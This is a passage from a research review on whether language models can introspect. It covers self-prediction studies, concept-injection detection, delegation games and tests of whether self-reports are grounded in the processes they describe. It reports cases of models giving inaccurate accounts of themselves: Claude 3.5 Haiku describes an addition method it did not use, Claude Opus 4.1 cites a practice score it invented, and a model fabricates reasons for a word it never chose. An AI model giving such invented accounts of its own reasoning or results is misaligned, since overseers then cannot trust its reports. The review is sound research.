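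That figure needs the same correction for chance as the planted hints. Among 2,500 pairs, a difference of 3.7 points means about 92 more changes in one direction than in the other. The reported significance level implies about 350 changes in total, so as many as 260 could have been random variation, in which case religion had no influence on them for the model to disclose. If every mention came from the other 90 or so, models disclosed the influence in nearly half of those cases. The study also kept only details that models cited in at most 30 per cent of changed decisions, so it shows that unmentioned influences occur without planted answers, but not how common they are.

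The order of the listings is also a natural influence, since one flat always comes first. An experimenter can show each pair several times in both orders and keep the pairs where the model reliably chooses whichever flat is first. For those pairs, the model should say that it would have chosen the other flat if the order had been reversed. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers failed a similar test when they denied that the position of the stockings had affected their choice.

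## Comparing the model's self-knowledge with an outside observer's

Suppose a model predicts that it would still choose flat A if the rent rose by £100, and it is right. It may have used information that only it has, or it may have made the guess that anybody would make after reading the two listings. To find out which, the experimenter gives the same listings to an outside observer, such as a second model, and asks what the first model would choose. If the first model predicts its own choice correctly for 80 of 100 pairs and the observer manages 78, the first model could have been nearly as accurate without any private information. If the observer manages only 55, the first model may have privileged access.

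Nisbett and Wilson's job-applicant study compared people's self-knowledge with that of outside observers. With language models, the experimenter can control exactly what the observer knows, which largely determines what the comparison can show.

| Observer | What it has to go on | What the model's advantage would rule out | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | The listings and general knowledge | Any capable model could guess the choice | The observer has never seen the first model choose |
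| A different model trained on the first model's choices | The listings and a record of behaviour | Patterns in past choices are enough | The two models may be too different for one to imitate the other |
| A near twin, such as the same design trained from a different random start | Almost the same knowledge and habits | The advantage comes from similarity | Very little, but twins may disagree too rarely for a small advantage to show |
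| A simple classifier | Only the words of the listings | Cues in the input give the answer away | A stronger classifier might find more cues |

An observer model can also predict poorly because it is less capable than the model it observes, so researchers often have the two models swap roles. If each model predicts its own behavior better than the other model predicts it, a difference in general ability cannot explain both results.

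### Models trained to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reported the first major positive result in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions. One prompt quoted an unfinished sentence and asked for the second character of the continuation the model would write. Others asked whether the model's answer would be an even number, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking option. The researchers asked about a property because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and just respond. The models had to reply without writing any reasoning first.

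Without training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. They also trained each observer on 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Model to predict | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the trained observer |
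|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

More training did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. The observers' training prompts addressed them as "you" while describing another model's behaviour. This could have confused them, but Binder and colleagues doubt it mattered after so many examples. For the older GPT-3.5, the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points.

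The trained models also had information about themselves that the examples did not contain. Suppose a model continues a list of animals with "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, so the second character is "a" 70 per cent of the time. The training examples gave only the most likely character, not the percentages. Even so, training models on their own behaviour cut the average error in their predicted percentages from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while the equivalent training for observers cut it only to 21.3.

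In another test, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to change its behaviour. The training data contained no hypothetical questions. On new prompts where GPT-4o's answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent. A model that had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour would have favoured the old answers.

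Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally compute "Fuji" and then output its second letter, "u". This would explain why the models could not predict the main character of a story they would write or the sentiment of a film review, because a model cannot compute a long text in a single step. Singh and colleagues point out that self-simulation would also give a model privileged access without second-order computation, because the model only has to compute its ordinary answer and extract a property of it.

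Binder and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. This kind of self-knowledge matters more for explaining decisions, but here the models' advantage over an outside observer disappeared. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.5 per cent for GPT-4o predicting Llama's.

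### Near twins and disagreements

Llama might predict its own output well by working out what a very similar model would write. Such a model could then predict Llama equally well, and GPT-4o would do worse only because it is so different. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed a test that takes similarity between models into account.

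They used pairs of sentences that differ slightly, where only one is grammatical. A model's probabilities show directly which sentence it favours:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked each model which sentence was better English, and calculated its reported preference from the probabilities of its two possible answers. If a model can access its own sentence probabilities, its reported preferences should follow its own direct preferences more closely than they follow another model's.

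A model's reported preferences may match its own direct preferences better than another model's without showing self-knowledge, because a similar model could match them just as well. For example, model X's reports might have a correlation of 0.20 with its own direct preferences and 0.12 with model Y's, but also 0.20 with those of a near twin of X. Song, Mahowald and Hu therefore compared every pairing of 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used a regression to predict each correlation from how closely the two models' direct preferences agreed, with an extra term for cases where a model was paired with itself. If a model had self-knowledge, its reports would match its own direct preferences more closely than similarity alone predicts.

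They found no such effect. The models chose the grammatical sentence much more often than chance by both methods, but the correlation between their reported and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. After adjusting for similarity, the models matched themselves slightly less closely than expected. The result was the same when the models judged which of two words better continued a text, even when the text was a random string of words and neither option was correct.

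The comparison with the closest twins is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that differed only in their random start had such similar direct preferences that even perfect self-knowledge would have given little advantage. Less similar pairs left more room for an advantage but still did not show one. The models also had no training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues' models did poorly without it. Lindsey considers the two studies compatible. He thinks models do predict themselves better than they predict other models because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this does not require awareness of how they process information.

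Agreement between models can also hide privileged access. If an observer would choose the same flat as the first model in 80 of 100 pairs, it can score 80 per cent by predicting its own choice each time. The other 20 pairs show whether the first model has information the observer lacks.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to hidden states. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes read that model's hidden states and others read those of a different model given the same question. Over all the questions, reading the model's own states gave little or no advantage. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of maths questions. On the questions where they differed, the model's own states gave an advantage of about 5 per cent for facts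 and none for maths.

Selecting disagreements puts the observer at a disadvantage, because on those questions its own success or failure is always the opposite of the model's. The observer had the same disadvantage in maths, but the model showed no advantage there, so the selection probably doesn't explain the whole result. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that retrieving a fact depends on what a particular model has memorised. Their probes show that the information exists in the hidden states, but a model may not be able to use it in a report.

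### Untrained peers and records of behaviour

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for privileged access in models that had no training in self-prediction. Their Introspect-Bench has four tasks. The model predicts a particular word in its own answer, predicts which side it will take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning, identifies which of several similar prompts led it to write a text, or writes clues that a fresh copy of itself must use to guess a secret word. Models generally scored higher on their own behaviour than peer models did on that same behaviour. A gap this large would appear about 2 per cent of the time if there were no real difference.

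The peers weren't trained on the first model's behaviour, so this comparison rules out far fewer alternative explanations than Binder and colleagues' did. It also doesn't adjust for how similar the models are. A model may guess a word from its own clues because the copy that wrote them has the same associations, and a very similar model would have them too.

On the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions of the answer it would give after reasoning were closer to that answer than its immediate answers were. However, the prediction prompt mentioned a detailed, step-by-step analysis, which may have made the model consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues found a possible sign of this in Qwen3-32B, where the prediction prompt spread the model's attention over more of the text, which they suggest leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. A model could produce a better answer this way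 without predicting anything about itself.

An observer with a record of a model's behaviour can predict that behaviour better than the model can. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways on new questions. Given a record of their own past behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with the results, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 with the same records. The models did no better with their own record than with another model's, so the useful information was in the record. Mayne and colleagues had similarly found that borrowed explanations helped predictors almost as much as a model's own.

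### Limiting the observer's computation

An observer that can run the first model without limit will eventually learn more about that model's choices than any self-report could reveal. Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore compare a self-report only with outside methods that use no more computation than the report does.

Their experiment concerned sampling temperature, which Comșa and Shanahan's model had estimated from its own text. Four models from OpenAI and Google wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures), then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. Other models that saw the prompt and the sentence judged the temperature equally well, but neither the models' judgements of themselves nor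 those of other models beat chance.

The limit on computation also raises doubts about more successful experiments. Producing a one-word answer takes about as much computation as predicting its second character, so an observer that can query Llama could ask it the original question. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this, but Song and colleagues still cite the Binder study as evidence of privileged access. That is hard to reconcile with Song and colleagues' own definition, because their discussion of temperature allows the outsider to prompt the model.

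The random attribute weights that Plunkett and colleagues taught GPT-4o have a similar problem. Singh and colleagues note that an observer who can sample the model's choices can estimate those weights. I roughly calculate that ten error-free choices between random pairs would let an observer estimate five weights with a correlation of about 0.75. GPT-4o's own reports, averaged over ten per character, had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights, or 0.74 after the model was trained in reporting. Real choices contain errors, so the observer would do somewhat worse, but watching the model choose might still be as informative as asking it.

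Self-reports would be more valuable when each choice takes a lot of time or compute to observe, for example when a model decides only after hours of work. But self-simulation is least likely to help in these cases, since the models could not predict even the main character of a short story.

### Labels that the input gives away

Some researchers have asked models to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. An outsider who sees only the text cannot see those states, so this task seems to guarantee that the model has privileged access. Singh and colleagues tested whether the labels could be predicted from the text alone.

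Ji-An and colleagues used sentences describing acceptable or unacceptable actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. They trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds using a model's hidden states, then labelled each new sentence high or low according to how far its hidden state pointed in the probe's direction. The model saw some sentences with their labels and had to label others. The researchers took its success as evidence that it could monitor its own hidden states. But because the probe had learned to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, the model could also have succeeded by judging the actions described in the sentences.

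Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The resulting direction still described something about the hidden states but no longer corresponded to the meaning of the sentences. Accuracy for two Llama 3.1 models fell almost to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label.

Ji-An and colleagues had also derived labels without a moral probe, from the directions in which the hidden states varied most. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from the sentences' word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the model processes it in context. The classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the models did.

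Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a prompt contradicted a fact that the model had learned, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon's team measured how strongly the hidden states represented the true and false answers, divided each measure into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues' classifier received only the embeddings of two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome".

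| Model and answer | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42% | 50% |

These controls show that a model could do the tasks without privileged access, but models may still have such access. The shuffled labels may also have been too arbitrary to learn from the few hundred examples in the prompt, even for a model that could monitor its hidden states.

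An experiment with flats could have the same flaw. If researchers label hidden states by how strongly they favour flat A, a model could predict most labels by checking whether flat A is brighter. A classifier that sees only the two listings would reveal this.

### Choosing whether to answer or delegate

A model can also make verbal predictions and reports by imitating the self-descriptions in its training text. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoids relying on such statements by testing whether a model uses information about itself when it makes choices.

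Ackerman first gave 17 models a baseline test of difficult questions about science and general facts. Each model then played a game with an imaginary teammate, where the goal was to get as many questions right as possible between them. The prompt began with a practice phase of 50 questions, which showed the model's own answers without marking them right or wrong, and showed whether the teammate had been right. In the main phase, the model could either answer each new question or delegate it to the teammate.

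Suppose the model and the teammate can each answer 60 of 100 questions. If the model delegates 40 at random, it should get 36 of its remaining 60 right and the teammate should get 24 of the 40 right, for a total of 60. If it instead delegates the 40 it would have got wrong, and the teammate still gets 60 per cent of those right, the total rises to 84. A model with useful information about its own knowledge should therefore delegate mainly the questions it missed on the baseline test.

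It could also delegate whatever looks hard to anyone. To control for this, Ackerman recorded each question's subject, its length, the proportion of characters that were not letters and, for the science questions, how difficult people had rated it. Where possible, he also asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer. He then calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after removing what a third can explain. With one control, the formula is

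partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)),

where 1 is whether the model got the question right at baseline, 2 is whether it chose to answer in the game, and 3 is visible difficulty. Suppose r₁₂ is 0.40 and visible difficulty has a correlation of −0.5 with each of the others. The partial correlation is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.20, so visible difficulty accounted for half of the original figure.

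Many of the models had significant partial correlations, but the highest was only 0.3, and few models succeeded on all four sets of questions. Newer models tended to do better. Baseline correctness is a crude measure of confidence, because a model can guess correctly or be confidently wrong. For multiple-choice questions, Ackerman also measured how widely each model spread its probability over the options at baseline. This spread predicted delegation better than correctness did, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model.

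The models often made poor use of whatever information they had. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with its teammate than the stronger of the two would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

Delegation was still more informative than asking the models how confident they were. Compared with their delegation decisions, their stated confidence depended more on visible difficulty and, in most cases, less on how they had spread their probability at baseline. Their explanations were worse. When the prompt did not restrict its response to one letter, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes justified its decision by citing a practice score for itself, which it had invented, since nobody had marked its answers.

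In another game, Ackerman told the models that their previous answer to a question was wrong, without showing them what it had been, and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid it. As a control, Ackerman instead told the models that the previous answer had been lost, to measure how often their answers changed anyway. If a model changes 20 per cent of its answers in the control and 60 per cent in the game, it scores 0.5, because it has gained 40 of a possible 80 percentage points. The best models scored about 0.5. On both sets of questions used for this analysis, only three OpenAI models had results that random guessing, implausible answers or added noise could not explain.

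Ackerman's controls cover only the features he thought to measure, and the delegation game has no outside observer. Ashuach and colleagues' results suggest that an observer could do well at the game, since models tend to fail on the same questions. In a stricter version, a second model trained on the first model's baseline results would decide which questions the first should delegate. If its decisions were as good as the first model's, the game would not show privileged access.

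### Animals that can decline a test

Ackerman adapted the delegation game from experiments on animals, which cannot report their confidence in words. In these experiments, an animal has to remember something or judge a fine difference, and on some trials it can decline the test. If it declines mainly the difficult tests, and does better on tests it accepts than on those it is forced to take, its choices contain information about how likely it is to succeed.

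Animals and language models can both succeed in such tests without self-knowledge, but in different ways. An animal that earns rewards over many trials may learn which stimuli to avoid. Ackerman's models got no feedback on their answers, so they could not learn this during the game, but their training text contains many human opinions about which questions are hard. When Ackerman removed the teammate and let the models pass, as animals can, their choices depended more on how hard the questions looked.

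A deeper objection is that declining a test requires only first-order uncertainty. Singh and colleagues report that researchers including Smith and Hampton presented evidence that animals monitor their own uncertainty, and that Carruthers responded that first-order processes could explain this evidence. Suppose a model chooses whichever response has the highest internal score, and "pass" always scores 2. If flat A scores 5 and flat B scores 1, the model picks flat A. If they score 1.5 and 1.4, it passes. The model passes on exactly the close choices, although nothing in it represents that it is unsure.

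Ackerman tested a version of this explanation by first asking the model only whether it would answer or delegate, then showing the question again if it chose to answer. This kept the possible answers from competing directly with the option to delegate. The correlations were smaller but generally remained, which rules out the simplest form of the explanation. However, a weak memory of the relevant fact could still affect the decision without the model representing that memory as weak.

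The objection matters for Singh and colleagues' strong definition of introspection. It matters less for privileged access, because even a weak memory is information that an outsider may lack. It hardly matters to a company that only wants its model to hand over the questions it would get wrong. Singh and colleagues note that animal researchers made progress on the underlying mechanism only when they combined behavioural tests with evidence from the brain. The mechanism should be easier to study in language models, because researchers can read all of a model's hidden states and change them while it is deciding.

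## Testing whether a report depends on the process it describes

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one part of its computation estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. Anthropic researchers traced these steps in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and also asked the model how it got its answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method taught in schools.

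The model had probably learned this description from text in which people explain addition, and had learned to add in some other way. Lindsey mentions mistaken accounts of calculation as examples of inaccurate self-reports. But if the model had carried the 1 internally, its description would have been accurate and might still have come from the same text. Comparing the description with the computation would not show where the description came from, so a test of grounding has to change the computation itself.

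### Two routes to a correct report

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on choices that favour bright flats, and the model then correctly reports that light matters to it. Training could have produced this report in either of two ways.

| Route | What produces the choices | What produces the report |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Training creates a preference for light, which causes the choices | The same preference causes the report |
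| Bypassed | Training creates a preference for light, which causes the choices | Training also creates a stored description, "light matters", which causes the report |

Morris and Plunkett named the second route causal bypassing, because the effect of training reaches the report without passing through the preference.

To tell whether a report depends on the preference or on a stored description of it, the researchers need to change the preference alone. Further fine-tuning on choices in which dim flats win can change both, and the report will then be correct either way. If the researchers could remove the preference from inside the model and leave everything else intact, brightness would stop affecting the choices. A report grounded in the preference would then stop mentioning light, while one based on the stored description would still mention it.

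This objection applies to the random-weight experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, and a similar one applies to planted hints. A hint such as a colleague's remark can sway the model's choice, and the model can separately read the remark and guess that it mattered.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey looked for a change that could plausibly affect the report in only one way. He told Claude models that researchers could inject "thoughts" into their processing, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. On some trials, he added a vector for an unrelated concept, such as bread, to the model's hidden state from just before the question until the end of the response. He made the vector by recording the hidden state just before the model responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection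 before writing the concept's name, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. At the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one.

The design seemed to avoid causal bypassing because a vector for bread has nothing to do with the idea of being injected, so it is hard to see how it could produce a "yes" unless the model detected the change. Naming the concept is much weaker evidence, because steering towards bread makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Morris and Plunkett considered detection the strongest existing test against causal bypassing.

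A vector might also make the model say "yes" to anything. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

### An opening to mention bread

A less obvious form of bypassing is still possible. Steering towards bread may make the model more likely to mention bread. Only a "yes" gives it a reason to do so, because it then has to say what the thought was about. The vector could therefore make a "yes" more likely because that answer leads to bread, without the model detecting anything.

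Lindsey also tested whether the model was saying "yes" mainly to introduce the injected concept. The revised prompt told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It could then mention the injected concept whichever answer it gave, so if that had been its main reason for saying "yes", the rate should have fallen sharply. Opus 4.1 still reported an injection in nine of 50 trials (18 per cent), though the rate is imprecise with so few trials.

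Macar, Lindsey and colleagues repeated this test with two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. They also tried a prompt that rewarded detection but penalised the model for naming any concept. Detection continued at moderate rates under both prompts, with no false positives, so the tendency to introduce a topic seems unlikely to explain most of the detections.

Lederman and Mahowald found a different problem when they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Injection did not generally make the models agree with plainly false statements, but Qwen agreed with some very odd claims when the questions closely resembled the injection prompt. At one setting, it said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without injection, it never agreed with the claim about the cow.

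At the same setting, Qwen reported thoughts injected into itself more often than either of these, so the tendency to agree does not explain all the detections. But because of that tendency, a control question about snakes or penguins is too easy. In the flats example, researchers who steer a preference and ask whether it influenced the choice should also ask, in the same wording, about an influence they did not introduce.

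Another of Lederman and Mahowald's controls shows that such a comparison can mislead. They asked the models whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model, about which the models had no evidence. At some layers the models said "yes" much less often than when asked about themselves. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence that the models had direct access to their own states. But the prompt about the other model was also much longer. When they wrote an equally long prompt about the model itself, the detection rate fell too. A short prompt about another model raised the "yes" rate, though often not to the rate for questions about the model itself. Lederman and Mahowald are now less confident in their original interpretation.

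### Detecting a change without identifying it

The injection experiments also give different results for noticing a change and identifying what changed. Across 821 concepts, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9 per cent of its coherent responses, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent. For Llama, the highest rates were 31.7 and 12.9 per cent.

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected concept, 74.8 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the vector represented. If the models could partly read the injected concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it.

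Lederman and Mahowald then stopped the injection at the end of the question, before Qwen began its response. The detection rate barely changed, but for injections in the later layers Qwen mentioned the right concept far less often. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words on average, and correct names after about 15 to 43, depending on the layer. Continued injection therefore seems to push Qwen gradually towards the right word after it has already reported a detection.

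When a model says "I detect an injected thought about bread", it claims that a thought was injected and that the thought was about bread. These claims therefore have different support. The model may have detected the injection but named bread because of steering or guesswork. Similarly, a model explaining a steered choice of flat might register that something had influenced it and then guess that it was the light.

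*Don't Ask* (2026) reports a related problem with numerical ratings. Steering models along directions that represent emotions changed their ratings of their own states as expected, so the ratings depended on something internal. But a rating was often more closely associated with a probe for a different concept than with the probe for the state the model was rating. In the flats example, steering a preference for light might raise the reported weights for floor area and every other attractive feature as well as the weight for light. Researchers would need to check all the reported weights before concluding that the report described the preference for light.

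### Telling an injection from a prompt

In Lindsey's experiment, the statements "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that detects only that something is unusual would get the same score as one that specifically detects injections. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which nothing was injected but the prompt contained a long series of instructions such as "You are obsessed with [concept]."

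The models first had only the original two options, an injection or no intervention. Gemma 3 27B claimed an injection in 10.9 per cent of trials that had one and in 48.5 per cent of trials with the obsessive prompt. It made no such claims in ordinary trials. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B also reproduced Lindsey's result and mistook many manipulated prompts for injections.

These mistakes might have happened because neither option described a manipulated prompt, so Singh and colleagues added a third. The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B answered with one of the two wordings they tried.

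| What the researchers did | Model reported no intervention | Model reported an injection | Model reported a manipulated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama reported an intervention in 77.8 per cent of trials with an injection, but attributed it to an injection only slightly more often than to the prompt. With the other wording, its accuracy was near chance and it favoured the answer "injection". Qwen3-32B mostly reported no intervention. No model that had reproduced Lindsey's result with two options could reliably distinguish the interventions with three.

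Llama's answers contain some information about the source. When it reported either kind of intervention, it called the intervention an injection in 52 per cent of trials with an injection (40.2 / 77.8) and 38 per cent of trials with a manipulated prompt (17.3 / 45.0). But the difference is small, and the results varied widely between concepts.

Oddly, Llama also reported no intervention in 55 per cent of the trials with a manipulated prompt. The manipulation, such as a paragraph declaring that everything is about sushi, was visible in the prompt, so a model could notice it without introspection. Llama may have misunderstood what counted as manipulation, in which case its errors are partly a failure to follow the instructions. Without claiming that the models lack introspection, Singh and colleagues conclude that success with two options cannot demonstrate it, and that even success with three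 would not show that a model represents its own states.

A "yes" can depend on an internal change, which makes it a grounded report that something is unusual. But in the three-way test, the model gives much the same answer when the cause is the text, so the "yes" is not yet a grounded report that somebody altered the model's hidden states.

### Tracing how an injection produces a "yes"

Researchers can test for bypassing more directly by finding the components that connect the injection to the answer. Macar and colleagues did this in Gemma 3 27B, using a separately trained tool that breaks part of the model's computation into "features", each active in particular circumstances.

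By default, a set of gate features promotes the answer "No". Injecting a concept activates many other features in the layers just after the injection, and these make the gates less active, so the model can answer "Yes". Different concepts activate different early features, but these features act on many of the same gates.

Macar and colleagues tested the gates by changing their activity. When they injected a concept but restored the 200 strongest gates to their normal activity, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' activity from an injected trial into a trial without an injection, the model claimed a detection in up to 25.1 per cent of cases. Restoring the gates had less effect on the model's accuracy at naming the concept when forced to answer, which fell from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. This is evidence that detection and identification rely largely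 on different mechanisms.

Macar and colleagues also found evidence against a simple bias towards "yes". They took pairs of concepts that the model detected easily, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the result in both directions. In 23.3 per cent of 1,000 pairs, both directions led to a detection. A single "yes" direction may contribute, but it cannot explain this result, because reversing a vector that pushes the model towards "yes" should push it towards "no".

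Zou and colleagues object that features from a separately trained tool may not match the model's own computation, so they studied attention heads, the model's built-in components for moving information between positions in the text. In their task, a model names which of ten positions the researchers altered. They found that 32 gate heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any change, and one or two router heads in a later layer influenced which position it named.

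When the researchers restored the gate heads to their normal outputs, all three of their models more often reported no change. When they redirected the router heads' attention to a different position, that position became the most common answer, although the effect was weaker in Gemma 3 12B. The text was the same throughout, so these reports depended on the models' internal signals.

However, an injected vector may be unusually easy to detect. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into OLMo 3 32B's representation of one of nine sentences, then tested whether the model and a probe could identify which sentence had been altered. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model was at chance (11.1 per cent). By the end of the base model's training, the model reached 89.6 per cent. The probe scored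 37.2 per cent even before any training, so the model's architecture alone carries some trace of the injection forward.

A model could learn to report such a trace without being able to inspect its ordinary computation. Rubin and colleagues point out that their probe does not show which signal the model uses. They cite Tang and colleagues, who found that accurate reports of internal signals can rely on correlated information instead of the signal itself, and that training on interventions reduces this reliance. A preference for light acquired in training may leave nothing as conspicuous as an injected vector, so detecting injections does not show that the model can report the preference.

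### Asking whether the model meant its answer

In another experiment, which is closer to an ordinary choice, Lindsey asked Claude models for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but replaced the response with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually replied that it was an accident. When he also added the vector for bread to the hidden states before the replaced response, Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

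Adding the vector only during the follow-up question did not have a similar effect, so the model's answer about its intention depended partly on its hidden states from before the response. An experimenter could replace a model's choice of flat A with "B", ask whether the model had meant to choose flat B, and test whether steering it towards flat B beforehand changed the reply.

This is evidence that the report depends on an earlier state, but the state need not be an intention. As Lindsey acknowledges, a model could recompute what it would have said from the original text, or consult some representation between the text and its planned response. The vector might make "bread" seem to fit the sentence, and the model might then judge the fit. The model also invented reasons for a choice it had never made, which calls for further caution.

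### Choosing well before reporting well

Atkinson and colleagues studied preferences that come from training, without injecting anything when they asked for the report. Following the random-weight design, they trained Qwen3-32B on choices for 100 invented characters, but never on reports. They kept the original model fixed, trained an adapter (a small set of extra parameters), and saved copies of the adapter during training.

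| Saved copy | Correlation of choices with targets | Correlation of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| Early (checkpoint 1,000) | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later (checkpoint 3,000) | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The early model already followed the preferences well but could barely report them, so a model can follow a consistent decision rule without being able to describe it. The delay does not show whether the later reports drew on the preferences themselves or on a separate description that the model took longer to form.

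Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter one layer at a time to look for an internal difference between the two models. The layers whose removal made the model lose its preferences were about five or six places earlier in the later model than in the early one. They suggest that the model can report a preference only if the preference is available early enough for the model's existing mechanisms to put it into words.

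The researchers tested this by restricting which layers of Qwen3-14B they trained. After they trained all 40 layers, the model could not report its preferences accurately. Its reports were much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Training only later layers never produced the same improvement, so training fewer layers does not explain it. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed which layers they trained and the reports changed too.

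The delay between learning to choose and learning to report did not appear in every model. Gemma 4 31B also learned to do both accurately in some runs, but in those runs the two abilities improved together. Qwen3-32B's reports were also much better early in training when it could reason before answering. It may have worked out its preferences by considering examples, although Atkinson and colleagues did not establish this.

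### Comparing the parts used for choices and reports

If the same preference causes a choice and a report, the same parts of the model should matter for both. Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character. They added one adapter from each pair to the early model and the other to the later model. The adapters chose accurately in both models but reported accurately only in the later one.

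For every part of an adapter, they estimated how much it contributed to the model's choices and then how much it contributed to the reports. This gives two lists of numbers. Their attribution similarity is the cosine of the angle between the lists:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Let a be the scores for choices and b the scores for reports. Suppose an adapter has three parts, with scores of (3, 1, 0) for choices. If its scores for reports are (2, 1, 1), the similarity is 7 / (√10 × √6), or 0.90. If they are (0, 1, 3), the similarity is 0.10, because the part that contributes most to choices contributes nothing to reports.

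The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, the parts that mattered most for both reports and choices were in layer 38. In the unfaithful models, layer 38 mattered most for reports, but layer 49 mattered most for choices. Researchers can do this calculation without understanding the reports, so they could in principle apply it to claims they cannot check against behaviour.

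Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them with an intervention called cross-task patching. They ranked an adapter's parts by their importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked parts, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Unfaithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as faithful ones to recover the same share of the effect. Even randomly chosen parts recovered more of the effect in faithful adapters than in unfaithful ones. So in the faithful adapters, the parts that shape the choices also help produce the reports.

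In this comparison, every faithful adapter used the later model and every unfaithful one used the early model, so extra training could have changed the similarity for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing characters within the early model. There, the correlation between similarity and the faithfulness of the reports was only 0.20 (95 per cent interval 0.006 to 0.375). They describe this as a sign of life, not a finding in its own right.

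The method also cannot reliably classify a single model. The two groups' similarity scores overlap, and the scores for faithful models vary widely (standard deviation 0.26). A faithful model with a low score might be reporting accurately through a process separate from the one that makes its choices, as causal bypassing predicts, or the measure might have missed what the model's choices and reports share. Atkinson and colleagues tested only adapters and simple linear preferences over five attributes. A model that rejects every flat above a certain rent, or compares flats one feature at a time, might produce a different pattern.

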